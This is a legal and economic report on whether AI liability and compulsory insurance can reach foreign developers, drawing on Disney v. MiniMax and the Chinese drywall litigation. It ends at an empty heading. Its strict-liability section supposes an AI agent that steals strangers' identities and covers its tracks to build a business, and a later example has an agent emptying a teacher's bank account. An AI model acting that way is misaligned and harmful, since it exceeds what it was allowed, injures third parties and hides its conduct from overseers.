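# Whether AI liability and mandatory insurance can reach foreign developers

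## What it takes for a liability claim to reach a foreign developer

AI liability law lets people harmed by an artificial intelligence system claim compensation from those who built, sold or used it. Most of it is ordinary tort law, which covers wrongs between parties who need not have a contract with each other, and in the United States it comes mainly from the states rather than Congress. Liability also gives developers, the firms that train AI models and decide how to release them, a financial reason to take care. Mandatory insurance is a legal duty to hold a set amount of liability cover before carrying on an activity. Nearly every American state requires it of car owners, and some legal scholars want to require it of developers of the most capable AI models.

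Liability and mandatory insurance both rely on a court being able to take money from whoever caused the harm. A court can generally do this when a hospital in Ohio sues a developer in San Francisco. It is much less likely to succeed when the developer serves American users from Hangzhou or Singapore and has no office, staff or assets in the United States, because that developer can ignore the lawsuit in a way that a Californian firm cannot.

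One objection to AI liability is that it would favor foreign developers that courts cannot reach. If Congress made developers pay for harm and insure against it, domestic developers would have to cover premiums, lawyers and the occasional large award, and their prices would rise. A developer beyond the courts' reach would pay none of this and could undercut them with a comparable model. Customers would switch to the cheaper product, and the harm would continue, but victims would be worse off than before because they could not sue the developer responsible.

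Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, discusses Manus, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself). A Chinese startup, Monica AI, marketed it mostly to Westerners, and it ran on models from Alibaba, a large Chinese technology firm, and the American developer Anthropic. Ball argues that if a business used Manus and somebody was harmed, Anthropic would be the easiest firm to sue, however small its part. Ball attributes this to the habit of suing whoever has the most money, but Alibaba is rich too, and the likelier reason is that Anthropic is an American company and so easier to sue in an American court. Ball also thinks that a single bad ruling could delay American developers by months, which would matter in their competition with China. An opinion piece in The Daily Signal similarly complains that American developers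 have to plan around litigation while Chinese developers do not.

The objection holds only if absent developers are out of reach, they compete for the same customers, and nobody else has to pay in their place. Later cases test these premises. The objection does not depend on foreign firms being subject to more lenient law, and on paper they mostly are not.

### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

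A victim suing for negligence has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Courts tend to judge reasonable care narrowly. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025), a law professor, gives the example of a road accident involving an SUV. A court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether a developer followed established safety practices but not whether it should have built the model at all.

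Product liability holds makers and sellers responsible for injuries caused by defects in their products. American courts adopted it widely in the 1960s, when mass-produced goods were injuring people who could rarely prove what had gone wrong in the factory. How far it applies to AI is unsettled. Ramakrishnan identifies limits to its scope in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* where a developer releases a model openly or uses it only in-house.

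Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill that would apply a limited form of this rule to AI. For example, a user might tell an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent might do so by stealing strangers' identities and covering its tracks. In a negligence case, the victims would have to identify a precaution that the developer skipped and that would have prevented the thefts. Under the bill, they could win by showing that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any firm that had adapted the model intended or could have foreseen it. Ramakrishnan still prefers negligence as the main rule because it takes more account of the benefits that risky activities bring to other people. But when the developer is foreign, strict liability has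 the practical advantage that victims depend less on test records kept abroad and on the engineers there who could explain them.

### From the harm to the money

In a hypothetical case, a hospital in Ohio sends its record-keeping to a billing contractor. The contractor uses a chatbot that can edit files as well as answer questions. The chatbot's developer runs it from abroad and has no presence in the United States. When asked to remove duplicate entries, the chatbot deletes part of the hospital's medication records. The hospital turns ambulances away for two days and spends $4 million repairing the damage. It has no contract with the developer, so it sues in tort.

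A liability claim first needs a law that covers the harm. That is harder to find here because the hospital has lost money and data but no one has been physically hurt, and negligence law is more cautious about purely financial loss than about physical injury. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the developer's duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would, but a clumsy deletion may not meet that standard.

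The court must also decide which country's law applies, which lawyers call choice of law. It is usually the law of the place where the harm occurred. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), known as Rome II, makes this the general rule for torts, wherever the act that caused the damage took place. For defective products, it first looks to the law of the country where the victim lives, provided that someone marketed the product there. But the law of the defendant's own country applies if the defendant could not reasonably foresee that the product, or one of the same type, would be marketed in the victim's country. A laboratory that posts a model online for anyone to download might try to argue this, but a company selling subscriptions to Germans could hardly do so.

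American practice is less uniform. Under the older rule, according to *Excerpts from the 2nd Restatement*, courts applied the law of the state where the last event necessary for liability took place, which in practice meant the state of the injury. Most states have since adopted looser tests, which the American Law Institute, a private body that publishes influential summaries of the law, describes in its *Tentative Draft No. 3* (2022). Many courts apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, considering where the injury and the conduct took place and where the parties live. California courts apply the law of the state whose interests would suffer more if its law were not applied. These tests often still select the state of the injury. Symeonides, in *Choice of Law for Products Liability*, reviewed American product cases from 1989 to 2004. When the victim's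 home, the injury and the acquisition of the product were all in one state, courts applied that state's law 79% of the time, whether it helped the victim or the defendant. Everything in the hospital's case points to Ohio law, which would also apply to an American developer whose chatbot wrecked the same records.

The plaintiff must next serve the defendant, which means formally delivering the court papers. For a defendant in China, this usually requires following the Hague Service Convention, a treaty that sets the channels for sending legal documents abroad. The official route is slow, and plaintiffs would rather use email. Whether the treaty forbids service by email is still disputed, and *Choice of Law in the American Courts in 2025* (2026), an annual survey, includes the dispute among its cases.

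The court then needs personal jurisdiction, the power to bind this particular defendant. For a foreign firm, that depends on its dealings with the place where the victim sues. If the court has jurisdiction, the hospital can seek a judgment. The developer's absence may help the hospital at first, because a defendant that never appears risks a default judgment, which the court enters without a contested trial. But an Ohio judgment is not automatically binding in Hangzhou. Unless the developer has assets in the United States, the hospital must ask a court where the assets are to recognise the judgment, meaning to treat it as binding. Finally, the developer must have enough money to pay.

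All six steps have to succeed: a law that covers the harm, service, jurisdiction, judgment, recognition and payment. If each step independently had an 80% chance of success, the hospital would collect about 26% of the time, and a $4 million harm would cost the developer about $1 million on average. These odds are made up, and real ones vary from step to step, but the claim fails if any step has no chance of success. The hospital also has to pay its lawyers throughout, so it probably wouldn't sue over a smaller loss.

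### The developer that cannot pay

Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it cannot pay a judgment or when courts cannot enforce one against it. Early economic work on the subject dealt largely with firms that cannot pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because $30,000 is all they can lose. Such people therefore take up risky activities that they would avoid if they bore the full cost, and they take too little care when doing them.

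Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and h the harm. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h. An injurer with assets y smaller than h minimizes x + p(x)y instead, and so spends too little on care.

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of a party with $100,000 in assets and a 1% risk of causing $1,000,000 of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but the party's expected liability is only $1,000. A safety measure that costs $400 and lowers the risk to 0.9% is well worth buying for society, because it reduces expected harm by $1,000. The party doesn't buy it, because it reduces the party's expected liability by only $100.

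Mandatory insurance is meant to close this gap. If the law requires cover of $500,000, a fair premium is $5,000, and the party now bears half of the expected harm instead of a tenth. If the insurer also lowers the premium for safer conduct, the $400 measure saves $500 and becomes worth buying. Insurance has to be mandatory because a party with few assets has little reason to buy it voluntarily. In the $30,000 example, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. Weil (2026) applies this argument to AI in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The largest harms AI could cause far exceed what any developer is worth, and the part of a judgment above that value adds no deterrence. An insurer with its own capital at risk would have reason to examine a developer's models, charge more for dangerous ones and insist on repairs.

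The effect of mandatory insurance depends heavily on whether the insurer can tell how careful its customer is. In Shavell's model, a party with full compulsory cover and a premium that ignores its conduct has no reason to take care, and becomes more dangerous than it was without insurance. It is not clear that AI insurers can avoid this problem. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that they often cannot see which models their business customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist. Weil answers that insurers could price a developer's policy on its test results, computing power and range of uses, and could charge extra where the evidence is thin. That seems plausible for a developer that gives an insurer access to this information, but it helps less with an overseas firm that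 does not want to be insured.

### The developer that cannot be reached

A rich foreign developer presents a different problem from a poor domestic one. In *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish an injurer's lack of money, which caps what it pays, from its chance of escaping court, which reduces the expected payment by the same proportion whatever the size of the harm.

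If an accident causes $1,000,000 in harm, a firm that is certain to face judgment but owns only $100,000 will lose $100,000. A wealthy firm with a one-in-ten chance of having to pay also expects to lose $100,000, so both have the same weak reason to make an accident less likely. If automatic backups would halve the harm from an accident, the poor firm would still lose its $100,000 and gain nothing from them. The wealthy firm's expected payment would fall to $50,000, so it would have some reason to install them.

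The remedies differ as well. Extra insurance can cover damages that a poor firm couldn't pay itself. For defendants who often escape paying, economists usually recommend higher damages. If only one victim in ten collects, for example, the award would be multiplied by ten. That works tolerably at those odds, but no multiplier helps when there is almost no chance that an absent developer will pay, and a larger award is no easier to collect.

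Requiring insurance does not solve the problem by itself either. Insurers base premiums on the claims they expect to pay, so if no claim against the developer can succeed, the fair premium is close to zero and gives the developer little reason to be careful. In *Liability and Insurance Comments*, Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California working group that insurance would probably not work without liability. A developer that can ignore a judgment can also ignore an order to buy insurance, unless the government can withhold something the developer wants, such as access to the market.

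Shavell's remedies include making other parties liable for the injurer, which reduces risk to the extent that they have assets at stake and can control the injurer's behavior. For an absent developer, the candidates are the deployer, a distributor, and an insurer with assets in the country. The deployer, here the billing contractor, chose the chatbot and used it on the hospital's files, though it may know little about how the model behaves. A distributor, such as the online marketplace where the contractor found the chatbot, can stop offering it. The hospital might sue the insurer without first winning against the developer, if the law allows such a direct action, and the insurer can refuse to cover a developer that refuses to be inspected.

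## A Chinese AI developer in an American court: Disney v. MiniMax

On September 16, 2025, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued the makers of Hailuo AI in a federal court in Los Angeles. Hailuo turns written prompts into images and short videos, and the studios said a subscriber who asked for Darth Vader would get a polished, Hailuo-branded clip of him. The suit is about copyright, not injury or lost data, but it tests whether an American court will assert jurisdiction over a Chinese AI developer that objects. By the summer of 2026, the studios had overcome disputes over service and jurisdiction but did not yet have a judgment.

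Disney's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) names three defendants, though the studios were unsure how they were related. MiniMax is the Shanghai developer that presents Hailuo as its own work. Shanghai Xiyu Jizhi Technology (SXJT) is a Shanghai company that the studios believed to be either MiniMax's parent or the same business under another name. Nanonoble is a Singapore company that collects the subscription payments and is listed as the app's developer in Apple's App Store. The studios described no American office for any of them.

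### Serving the papers

A plaintiff in a federal court can serve a defendant abroad through the channels a treaty provides or, if no treaty applies, by a method likely to give proper notice. IP Litigator (2023) adds that a judge can order any other method that no treaty forbids. China belongs to the Hague Service Convention, so the papers normally go to its Ministry of Justice, which arranges delivery.

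Judge Stanley Blumenfeld threatened on December 19, 2025 to dismiss the case because the studios had not served the defendants within 90 days. The studios replied that the 90-day limit does not apply to defendants abroad (Levy, 2025, *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit*). Specialists had told them that service in China and Singapore could take 8 to 24 months.

Serving MiniMax by email would have been risky. Morrison Foerster's *Second Circuit Holds That the Hague Service Convention Prohibits Email Service* covers a suit by the owner of the "Baby Shark" trademarks against dozens of alleged counterfeiters in mainland China. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighboring states, held that the treaty rules out serving such defendants by email. The decision does not bind a judge in Los Angeles, but a plaintiff who relied on email there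 could later lose the judgment. IP Litigator describes a New York court that let a plaintiff serve foreign companies through the director of the US trademark office. The statute that allows this covers trademark disputes, so it would probably not help someone suing over an injury.

In March 2026, the defendants' American law firm, Quinn Emanuel, resolved the service problem by agreeing to accept service for all three companies, subject to the court's approval. *Disney v. Minimax case marches on as Disney served Quinn Emanuel attorneys* (2026), a post on the AI copyright blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, reports that the defendants would have until April 24 to respond. The defendants gave up little by agreeing, because a defendant that waives formal service can still object to jurisdiction.

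So the case is poor evidence that serving a developer through the treaty works when the developer wants to avoid the suit. MiniMax chose to appear, probably because it had a good deal to lose by staying away. Its parent company had listed in Hong Kong in January, and most of its revenue came from outside mainland China. A smaller developer could have waited a year or two for the official papers and then ignored them. The same blog post mentions a copyright suit against another Chinese company, Kunlun, which the plaintiffs had not yet been able to serve. Plaintiffs suing ByteDance had served it at its office in Sacramento.

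### One state or the whole country

Due process under the US Constitution limits a court's power over defendants from elsewhere. Since *International Shoe v. Washington* (1945), the Supreme Court has required a defendant to have "minimum contacts" with the place where the plaintiff sues. Courts in a company's home state have general jurisdiction, meaning they can hear any claim against the company, wherever the events took place. A corporation's home is normally where it is incorporated or has its main office, and for MiniMax neither place is in the United States.

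Anywhere else, the court needs specific jurisdiction. The defendant must have deliberately reached out to the place, which lawyers call purposeful availment, and the claim must arise from or relate to those dealings. The court then asks whether hearing the case would be fair. Loeb & Loeb's *Dow Jones and Company Inc v Perplexity AI Inc* (2025) describes how a New York court applied this fairness test when publishers sued Perplexity, an AI search company from San Francisco. The court weighed the burden on Perplexity against the publishers' interest in convenient relief, along with the interests of the state and the court system, and kept the case.

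Courts usually consider a defendant's contacts with a single state. Rule 4(k)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which dates from 1993, makes an exception for foreign companies that do business across the United States but not enough in any one state to be sued there. IP Update's *Rule 4(k)(2)* notes that lawyers also call it the national long-arm statute. The rule lets the plaintiff count contacts with the whole country if the claim arises under federal law, no state's courts could hear it, and jurisdiction is consistent with the Constitution.

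The studios could use this rule because copyright is federal law. The publishers suing Perplexity also brought a copyright case, but they could not use the rule because Perplexity is based in California, and a state's courts can always hear a claim against a company based there. For federal claims, it can therefore be easier to bring a Chinese developer than a Californian one before an American court outside California.

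### The order of May 2026

MiniMax and SXJT asked Blumenfeld to dismiss the claims against them for lack of jurisdiction. AI Law Wiki's *News Disney v MiniMax Motions Dismiss 2026* (2026) reports that they argued that MiniMax is only a brand name and that a court cannot have jurisdiction over a brand. They also argued that SXJT had directed nothing at the United States and that any American business belonged to Nanonoble. MLex's *MiniMax, Nanonoble move to dismiss studios' US copyright case* (2026) reports that Nanonoble instead challenged the copyright claims themselves.

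On May 22, 2026, Blumenfeld refused to dismiss the case. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary of the order, *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax*, no state had general jurisdiction over the defendants, so the studios had to show minimum contacts with the United States as a whole. The court found that an application to register MINIMAX as an American trademark was enough for a prima facie showing, which would support jurisdiction unless later evidence defeated it. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) attributes the trademark filings to SXJT.

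Rule 4(k)(2) applies only if no state has general or specific jurisdiction over the defendant. That seldom stops a plaintiff in California. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lets plaintiffs use the rule unless the foreign defendant names a state where they could have sued it, and few defendants want to do that. A defendant that consents to suit in another state after the case has begun may still not escape the rule. Arnold & Porter's *Lit Alerts* (2023) describes a case in which a plaintiff sued companies from China and Hong Kong in Texas, but the companies preferred California. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, held that their late consent to another court did not defeat jurisdiction in Texas.

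A trademark application may help establish jurisdiction because the applicant has to declare that it uses the mark in American commerce or intends to. That declaration makes it harder for a company to deny directing anything at the United States. According to the listing *MINIMAX Trademark*, SXJT applied in August 2024 and gave the end of that month as its first use in commerce.

The studios had offered much more than this. Hailuo was in the Apple and Google app stores, charged Americans in dollars through the payment company Stripe, and used the servers of Cloudflare, a San Francisco firm. Its terms of use sent disputes to the federal courts of the United States or the courts of Singapore. On paper, though, much of that business belonged to Nanonoble, the group's Singapore affiliate, which may be why a filing in SXJT's own name mattered so much. A more careful group could have made every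 American filing through Nanonoble, and trademarkregistration.app's *MINIMAX* shows that Nanonoble applied for the same mark in January 2025. If SXJT had left every filing to Nanonoble, the studios would probably have had to prove that SXJT controlled Nanonoble or acted through it.

SXJT may still win on jurisdiction. MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026) quotes Blumenfeld as writing that there was "competing evidence" on the point, which he had to resolve in the studios' favor at that stage. Later evidence could change that outcome. An appeals court could also ask how closely a claim about copied film characters relates to a trademark form.

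Jurisdiction also does not settle whether American law covers what a developer does at home. Nanonoble argued that the training on the studios' films took place in China, outside the scope of the US Copyright Act. Blumenfeld let the claims about training proceed along with those about Hailuo's output, but he was deciding only whether the studios had a plausible case.

### Indemnity, evidence and money

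When the studios' investigators signed in to Hailuo to generate examples for the lawsuit, they accepted its terms of use, which require users to hold Nanonoble harmless against claims arising from their use of the tool. MLex's *Nanonoble says it's shielded from movie studios' US copyright claims* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Nanonoble argued that the investigators were acting for the studios, so the studios must cover whatever Nanonoble owes them. If this argument succeeds, the studios could win the case and still have to pay their own damages.

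The studios' answer denies that the terms are enforceable. It was the latest filing as of June 29, when Chat GPT Is Eating the World posted *Disney seeks to invalidate Hailuo AI’s Terms of Use* (2026). The post recalls no earlier counterclaim of this kind in an AI copyright case and takes the number of defenses the studios raised as a sign that the counterclaim deserves to be taken seriously. For AI liability more generally, such terms are most dangerous for customers. The Ohio hospital in the earlier example never accepted the chatbot developer's terms and should not be bound by them. Its billing contractor did accept them, and a similar clause might let the developer pass the hospital's $4 million claim on to the contractor.

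*AI Back in Court* (Kastner, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the case was heading into discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. Discovery may test the defendants' cooperation more than the jurisdiction motion did, because Chinese law forbids companies to give foreign courts data stored in China without official approval, and the training records are presumably there.

Nobody has collected any money. The studios are seeking up to $150,000 per infringed work, AI Law Wiki reports, and with about 500 registrations at issue, the total could reach $75 million. The group could afford that. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports a cash balance of $1.32 billion and 60.8% of revenue from outside mainland China. It also reports no material contingent liabilities, so the group's managers apparently did not consider the lawsuit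 a serious financial threat. But those accounts belong to a Cayman Islands parent that the studios did not name as a defendant. Winning against SXJT or Nanonoble would not automatically give the studios access to the parent's money, and they would still have to get any judgment enforced abroad.

### Why most injury claims are harder

MiniMax also makes Talkie, a chatbot that competes with Character.AI in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. Sue Chinese AI Startup MiniMax* (2025). If an Ohio family sued because Talkie had encouraged their son to hurt himself, their claims would rest on state tort law, so they could not use Rule 4(k)(2), even in federal court. They would have to show that MiniMax had targeted Ohio in particular, and a federal trademark filing would be weak evidence of that. Some federal courts will hear a state claim alongside a federal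 one based on the same facts, but the family may have no federal claim.

In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court held, without a majority opinion, that New Jersey had no jurisdiction over an English company whose metal-shearing machine had cut off four of Robert Nicastro's fingers there. The company sold to Americans through an independent distributor in Ohio, and at most four machines had reached New Jersey. Four justices wanted proof that the company had targeted New Jersey itself, and accepted that a foreign firm might be subject to jurisdiction in the United States as a whole but not in any particular state. Two others thought that a single sale was too little. If Nicastro had been suing over copyright, he could have relied on the company's dealings with the entire country.

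The justices had already disagreed about component makers in *Asahi Metal Industry v. Superior Court* (1987). Asahi, a Japanese company, sold tire valves to a Taiwanese manufacturer, and one of them ended up on a motorcycle that crashed in California. The injured rider had settled by then, leaving only a dispute between the two Asian companies, so nearly all the justices thought it unfair to make Asahi defend itself there. Four justices thought it was enough for Asahi to know that its valves regularly reached California, while four others required something more, such as advertising in the state or designing the product for its market. The Court has never settled this, so it is also unclear whether such knowledge is enough when a developer's model reaches Americans inside another company's software.

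Victims did better in *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021). The Court held that Ford could be sued in Montana and Minnesota over crashes there, even though it had designed, built and first sold the cars involved elsewhere. Ford had advertised, sold and serviced the same models in both states for years, and the claims were related closely enough to that business. A developer that regularly does business in Ohio could therefore struggle to avoid a suit there by arguing that it trained its model in Hangzhou. But the Court expressly declined to consider internet transactions.

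In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), the Ninth Circuit took up part of that question. Brandon Briskin used his phone in California to buy clothes from a shop that processed payments through Shopify, a Canadian company. He claimed that Shopify had secretly installed tracking software on the phone and built a profile of him from the data. Shopify argued that it could not be sued in California because it treated Californians like everyone else. The court disagreed, holding that a company that knowingly takes data from a device in California can be sued there, even if it does the same thing everywhere. Companies that offer a uniform national service had often relied on the opposite view.

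*Briskin* binds only federal courts in the western states, where the law now favors plaintiffs against online businesses. In March 2026, for instance, another judge in the Central District of California, where the studios sued, upheld jurisdiction over two online retailers from Louisiana and Puerto Rico. Bloomberg Law's *BlenderBottle Advances Trademark Suit Over Mr. Pen Shaker Bottle* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs alleged enough to show that the retailers directed their business at California.

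### What Congress could change

A federal statute that let people sue over AI harm would make Rule 4(k)(2) available in cases like the Ohio family's. After *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), Congress may also be able to let courts hear claims against developers whose American contacts would otherwise be too weak.

Americans injured in attacks in Israel and the West Bank, and relatives of those killed, had tried for years to sue the Palestine Liberation Organization and the Palestinian Authority. Lower courts held that the two organizations did not have sufficient contacts with the United States. Congress responded in 2019 with a law that treated both as consenting to jurisdiction if they kept paying people who had killed or injured Americans, or if they carried out certain activities on American soil. The Supreme Court upheld the law. It reasoned that the strict limits on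 state courts exist partly to stop one state from intruding on another, a concern that does not arise when the federal government acts. The federal government also has power over foreign affairs, which states lack.

How far this extends to AI developers is uncertain. The 2019 law named two organizations with a long history of dealings with the American government, and it concerned attacks on Americans, where Congress has unusually strong interests. The Court declined to say where the limit lies. A law covering every foreign company whose software hurts an American would be much broader, and a court might still ask whether it was reasonable to make a small developer in Hangzhou defend itself in Ohio.

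It is also unclear whether *Fuld* loosens Rule 4(k)(2) without a new statute. A plaintiff could argue that it does, since the rule reaches as far as the Constitution allows. Blumenfeld did not need to rely on that argument. According to Loeb & Loeb, he still looked for minimum contacts with the United States eleven months after *Fuld*, and found them.

### Four foreign developers

Suppose an AI system harms someone in Ohio and its developer has no US office. The developer is easiest to sue if it sells subscriptions to Americans. It takes money from Ohio customers, usually knows their billing addresses and keeps serving them, much as Ford did in Montana. The hospital's claim would depend partly on where its billing contractor was. If the contractor had bought and used the chatbot in Ohio, an Ohio court would probably have jurisdiction. If the contractor ran its business from Texas, the developer's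 dealings would have been with Texas, and the hospital might have to sue there.

If an app is free, the victim can't cite payments from users, but the developer may still collect users' data or show them advertising. Under *Briskin*, a California court could count data taken from a phone that the developer knew was in California. An Ohio court might want more evidence that the developer had sought users in Ohio. The victim has a stronger position on federal claims. In *Lang Van v. VNG* (2022), the Ninth Circuit allowed a copyright suit against a Vietnamese company that had offered its music app to Americans. A developer that blocks American users has a much better defense, particularly if the user gained access by disguising their location. Developers that only publish a model's weights raise separate problems.

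A developer that sells only through an independent reseller can also profit from American customers while staying fairly safe from state-law claims. If a Hangzhou firm licenses its model to a Delaware software company that sells it nationwide, the firm is in roughly the same position as the English manufacturer in *Nicastro*. The firm would weaken that position by tailoring the product to Ohio customers or handling their support requests. The arrangement offers less protection against federal claims, because a license to sell across the United States is evidence that the firm targeted the country.

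The last developer does no American business and sells its AI agent only in Brazil. A customer there tells the agent to raise money, and the agent empties a retired teacher's bank account in Ohio. The developer will argue that it never dealt with Ohio or the United States, and it will probably win. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a court in Nevada could not hear a claim against a Georgia police officer who had seized two Nevada residents' cash at Atlanta's airport. The officer knew they had ties to Nevada, but the Court ruled that injuring a state's residents does not by itself count as dealing with the state.

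The teacher's lawyers might reply that the agent itself contacted her bank in Ohio, and that its acts should count as the developer's own. Courts have not yet settled that question. Current federal law would not help much either. The obvious statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets some victims of hacking sue but expressly excludes claims for negligent software design. Congress could write a new law and rely on *Fuld* to defend it. Even if the teacher won, she would have to collect her judgment from a company that earns nothing in the United States.

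## Collecting from a foreign manufacturer: the Chinese drywall litigation

After Hurricanes Katrina and Rita hit the Gulf Coast in 2005, American builders ran short of drywall, the gypsum board that lines interior walls. They imported hundreds of millions of square feet from China, and some of the boards gave off sulfur gas. The gas smelled foul, blackened copper wiring, and ruined refrigerators and air conditioners, and some residents complained of nosebleeds and headaches. Thousands of homeowners sued. In June 2009 a panel of federal judges sent all the federal cases to Judge Eldon Fallon in New Orleans.

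The drywall plaintiffs served papers in China on a manufacturer with almost nothing in the United States and, after more than ten years, received money. The studios suing MiniMax have not reached that stage.

### Knauf and Taishan

Two groups of companies made most of the defective board. One was Knauf, a German group that made its boards at a subsidiary in Tianjin. Its lawyers appeared in court in July 2009. Fallon held a test trial over one family's home and awarded the family $164,049.64, mostly for repairs. Knauf then agreed to repair about fifty other homes to the same standard, and in December 2011 it settled the remaining claims. Owners could have their homes fully repaired or take a fixed sum, and Knauf also paid their lawyers. Fallon later put the cost to Knauf and its distributors at about $1.1 billion, in an order on a later settlement, *In re Chinese-Manufactured Drywall* (U.S.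 District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2020).

Taishan Gypsum, from Shandong province, ignored the lawsuits. The plaintiffs served it through the Hague Service Convention on May 8, 2009. Three days later, according to the same court's 2016 order in *In re Chinese-Manufactured Drywall*, Taishan told its parent company that it was "not inclined to respond", while acknowledging that more than 70 million square feet of its board had gone to the United States. JLC's *Chinese Drywall Maker Loses a Round in Court* puts its earnings from those sales at almost $800,000 in Florida and $195,915 in Louisiana, and adds that 150 bad sheets can ruin a million-dollar home. On those numbers, giving up its American drywall trade would have cost Taishan far less than paying for the damage.

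Although Taishan did not appear, the plaintiffs still had to spend heavily to prove their losses. At a March 2015 hearing in *In re Chinese-Manufactured Drywall*, their lawyers said they had spent more than $200,000 on service of process and over $1 million on proving the default. This work led to a default judgment of $2.6 million in May 2010 for the owners of seven Virginia homes.

On the last day for an appeal, Taishan sent lawyers to argue that the court had no jurisdiction. The plaintiffs' lawyers flew to Hong Kong to question Taishan's staff, but the interpreters argued so much that Fallon could make little sense of the transcripts. He went there himself in January 2012 and presided over five days of questioning. That September he ruled that the court had jurisdiction.

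The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, agreed in January 2014 (Elrod 2014). According to 600 Camp's *Stream of commerce, from China to Virginia* (2014), Taishan had sold directly into Virginia, marked and modified its boards for a customer there, and planned to expand its sales. In May a second Fifth Circuit panel upheld jurisdiction in three more cases.

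### Taishan leaves and comes back

Five years after the first lawsuits, the plaintiffs had a judgment that Taishan could no longer appeal. Taishan fired its lawyers and failed to attend a hearing about its assets on July 17, 2014, so Fallon held it in contempt of court. He ordered it to pay a $40,000 penalty and $15,000 in legal fees, and barred Taishan and its affiliates from doing business in the United States until Taishan took part in the case. Any company that broke the ban would forfeit a quarter of its profits for the year.

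CNBM Group, a conglomerate wholly owned by the Chinese state, held its interest in Taishan through a chain of other companies. Its board voted 11–0 to respect Taishan's decision not to attend. The group had evidently considered which of its money a judge in New Orleans could take. Ten days before the hearing, it had told its subsidiaries to stop depositing money in New York banks and to have staff use personal email accounts for international business. In August a participant in a board meeting assured those present that "the domestic assets will not be subject to enforcement" whatever the American court decided.

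Fallon continued the case without Taishan. In September 2014 he certified a class action for the homeowners, who were asking for $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion. The plaintiffs' lawyers looked for anything they could seize, including cargo bound for retailers such as Target and the ships carrying it. They told Fallon they had found companies from the group in Oregon that were using an American court to recover their own money.

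When Fallon opened a hearing on damages in February 2015, a newly hired lawyer appeared for one of Taishan's affiliates. Taishan soon had new lawyers too, who said it had stayed away because it feared a legal system it did not understand. Fallon asked whether their firm would guarantee that Taishan would pay, but they would vouch only for what Taishan had told them. Fallon (2015), in *In re Chinese-Manufactured Drywall*, gave Taishan two weeks to pay the judgment, interest and costs before he would decide how far it could take part. Taishan paid $3.2 million, according to Biz New Orleans' *Order Outlines $3.2 Million Payments In Chinese Drywall Case*.

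### The state-owned parent

Taishan's parent companies had more money, but the one at the top, CNBM Group, could claim sovereign immunity because China owned all of it. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act generally prevents American courts from hearing suits against foreign governments and companies in which those governments directly own a majority.

The Act's exception for commercial activity applies only if the plaintiff's claim is based on that activity. CNBM Group had never made or sold drywall. It had helped direct the response to the lawsuits, but Fallon reasoned that this came after the harm and could not be the basis of a claim about defective boards. He also declined to treat Taishan's sales as CNBM Group's own, because the plaintiffs had not shown that CNBM Group ran Taishan day to day. He dismissed CNBM Group from the case in March 2016.

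The plaintiffs also had no success against the government agency that oversees China's largest state-owned companies. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Chinese Drywall Victims Face China's Legal Wall of Immunity* (2015) reports that they were still trying to serve the agency with the lawsuit more than a year after filing it. In April 2016 China's Ministry of Justice refused to deliver the court papers, saying that the agency was immune and that service would infringe China's sovereignty, according to Global Gypsum's *Chinese Ministry of Justice returns US lawsuit on defective gypsum wallboard*.

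Immunity did not protect the companies in between. In April 2017 Fallon upheld jurisdiction over three of them, one listed in Hong Kong and another in Shenzhen, treating them as a single business with Taishan for the claims under Louisiana law. Their appeal was still pending when the parties settled.

A private AI developer cannot claim sovereign immunity. A state-owned company that sold its own model to Americans would probably lose its immunity, since selling is commercial activity, but a state-owned parent that only held shares in the developer could keep its immunity, as CNBM Group did. Stengel (2017), a lawyer who represented CNBM Group, told a congressional commission that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act also limits punitive damages and the seizure of government property. A plaintiff who overcomes immunity from suit may therefore still have trouble collecting.

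### A settlement at a discount

In May 2019 the two sides went to mediation, and Taishan agreed to pay $248 million. Fallon gave final approval in January 2020. An equal split among the 3,948 known claimants would have given each about $63,000, less than half of what the family in the Knauf test trial had won. The claimants' lawyers were asking for roughly a third of the settlement in fees and costs. Several homeowners objected that they would have done far better if their drywall had come from Knauf. Fallon conceded that the money would not cover every repair.

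He approved the settlement mainly because a larger judgment might be worth nothing. Taishan had few or no assets in the United States, so the homeowners would have had to collect in China, which had no treaty with the United States on enforcing judgments. Some owners had also probably sued too late, and others could not prove that Taishan had made their drywall. The settlement was about a fifth of what the class had asked for in 2015, and the difficulty of collecting explains only part of that discount.

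### Seizing assets in the United States

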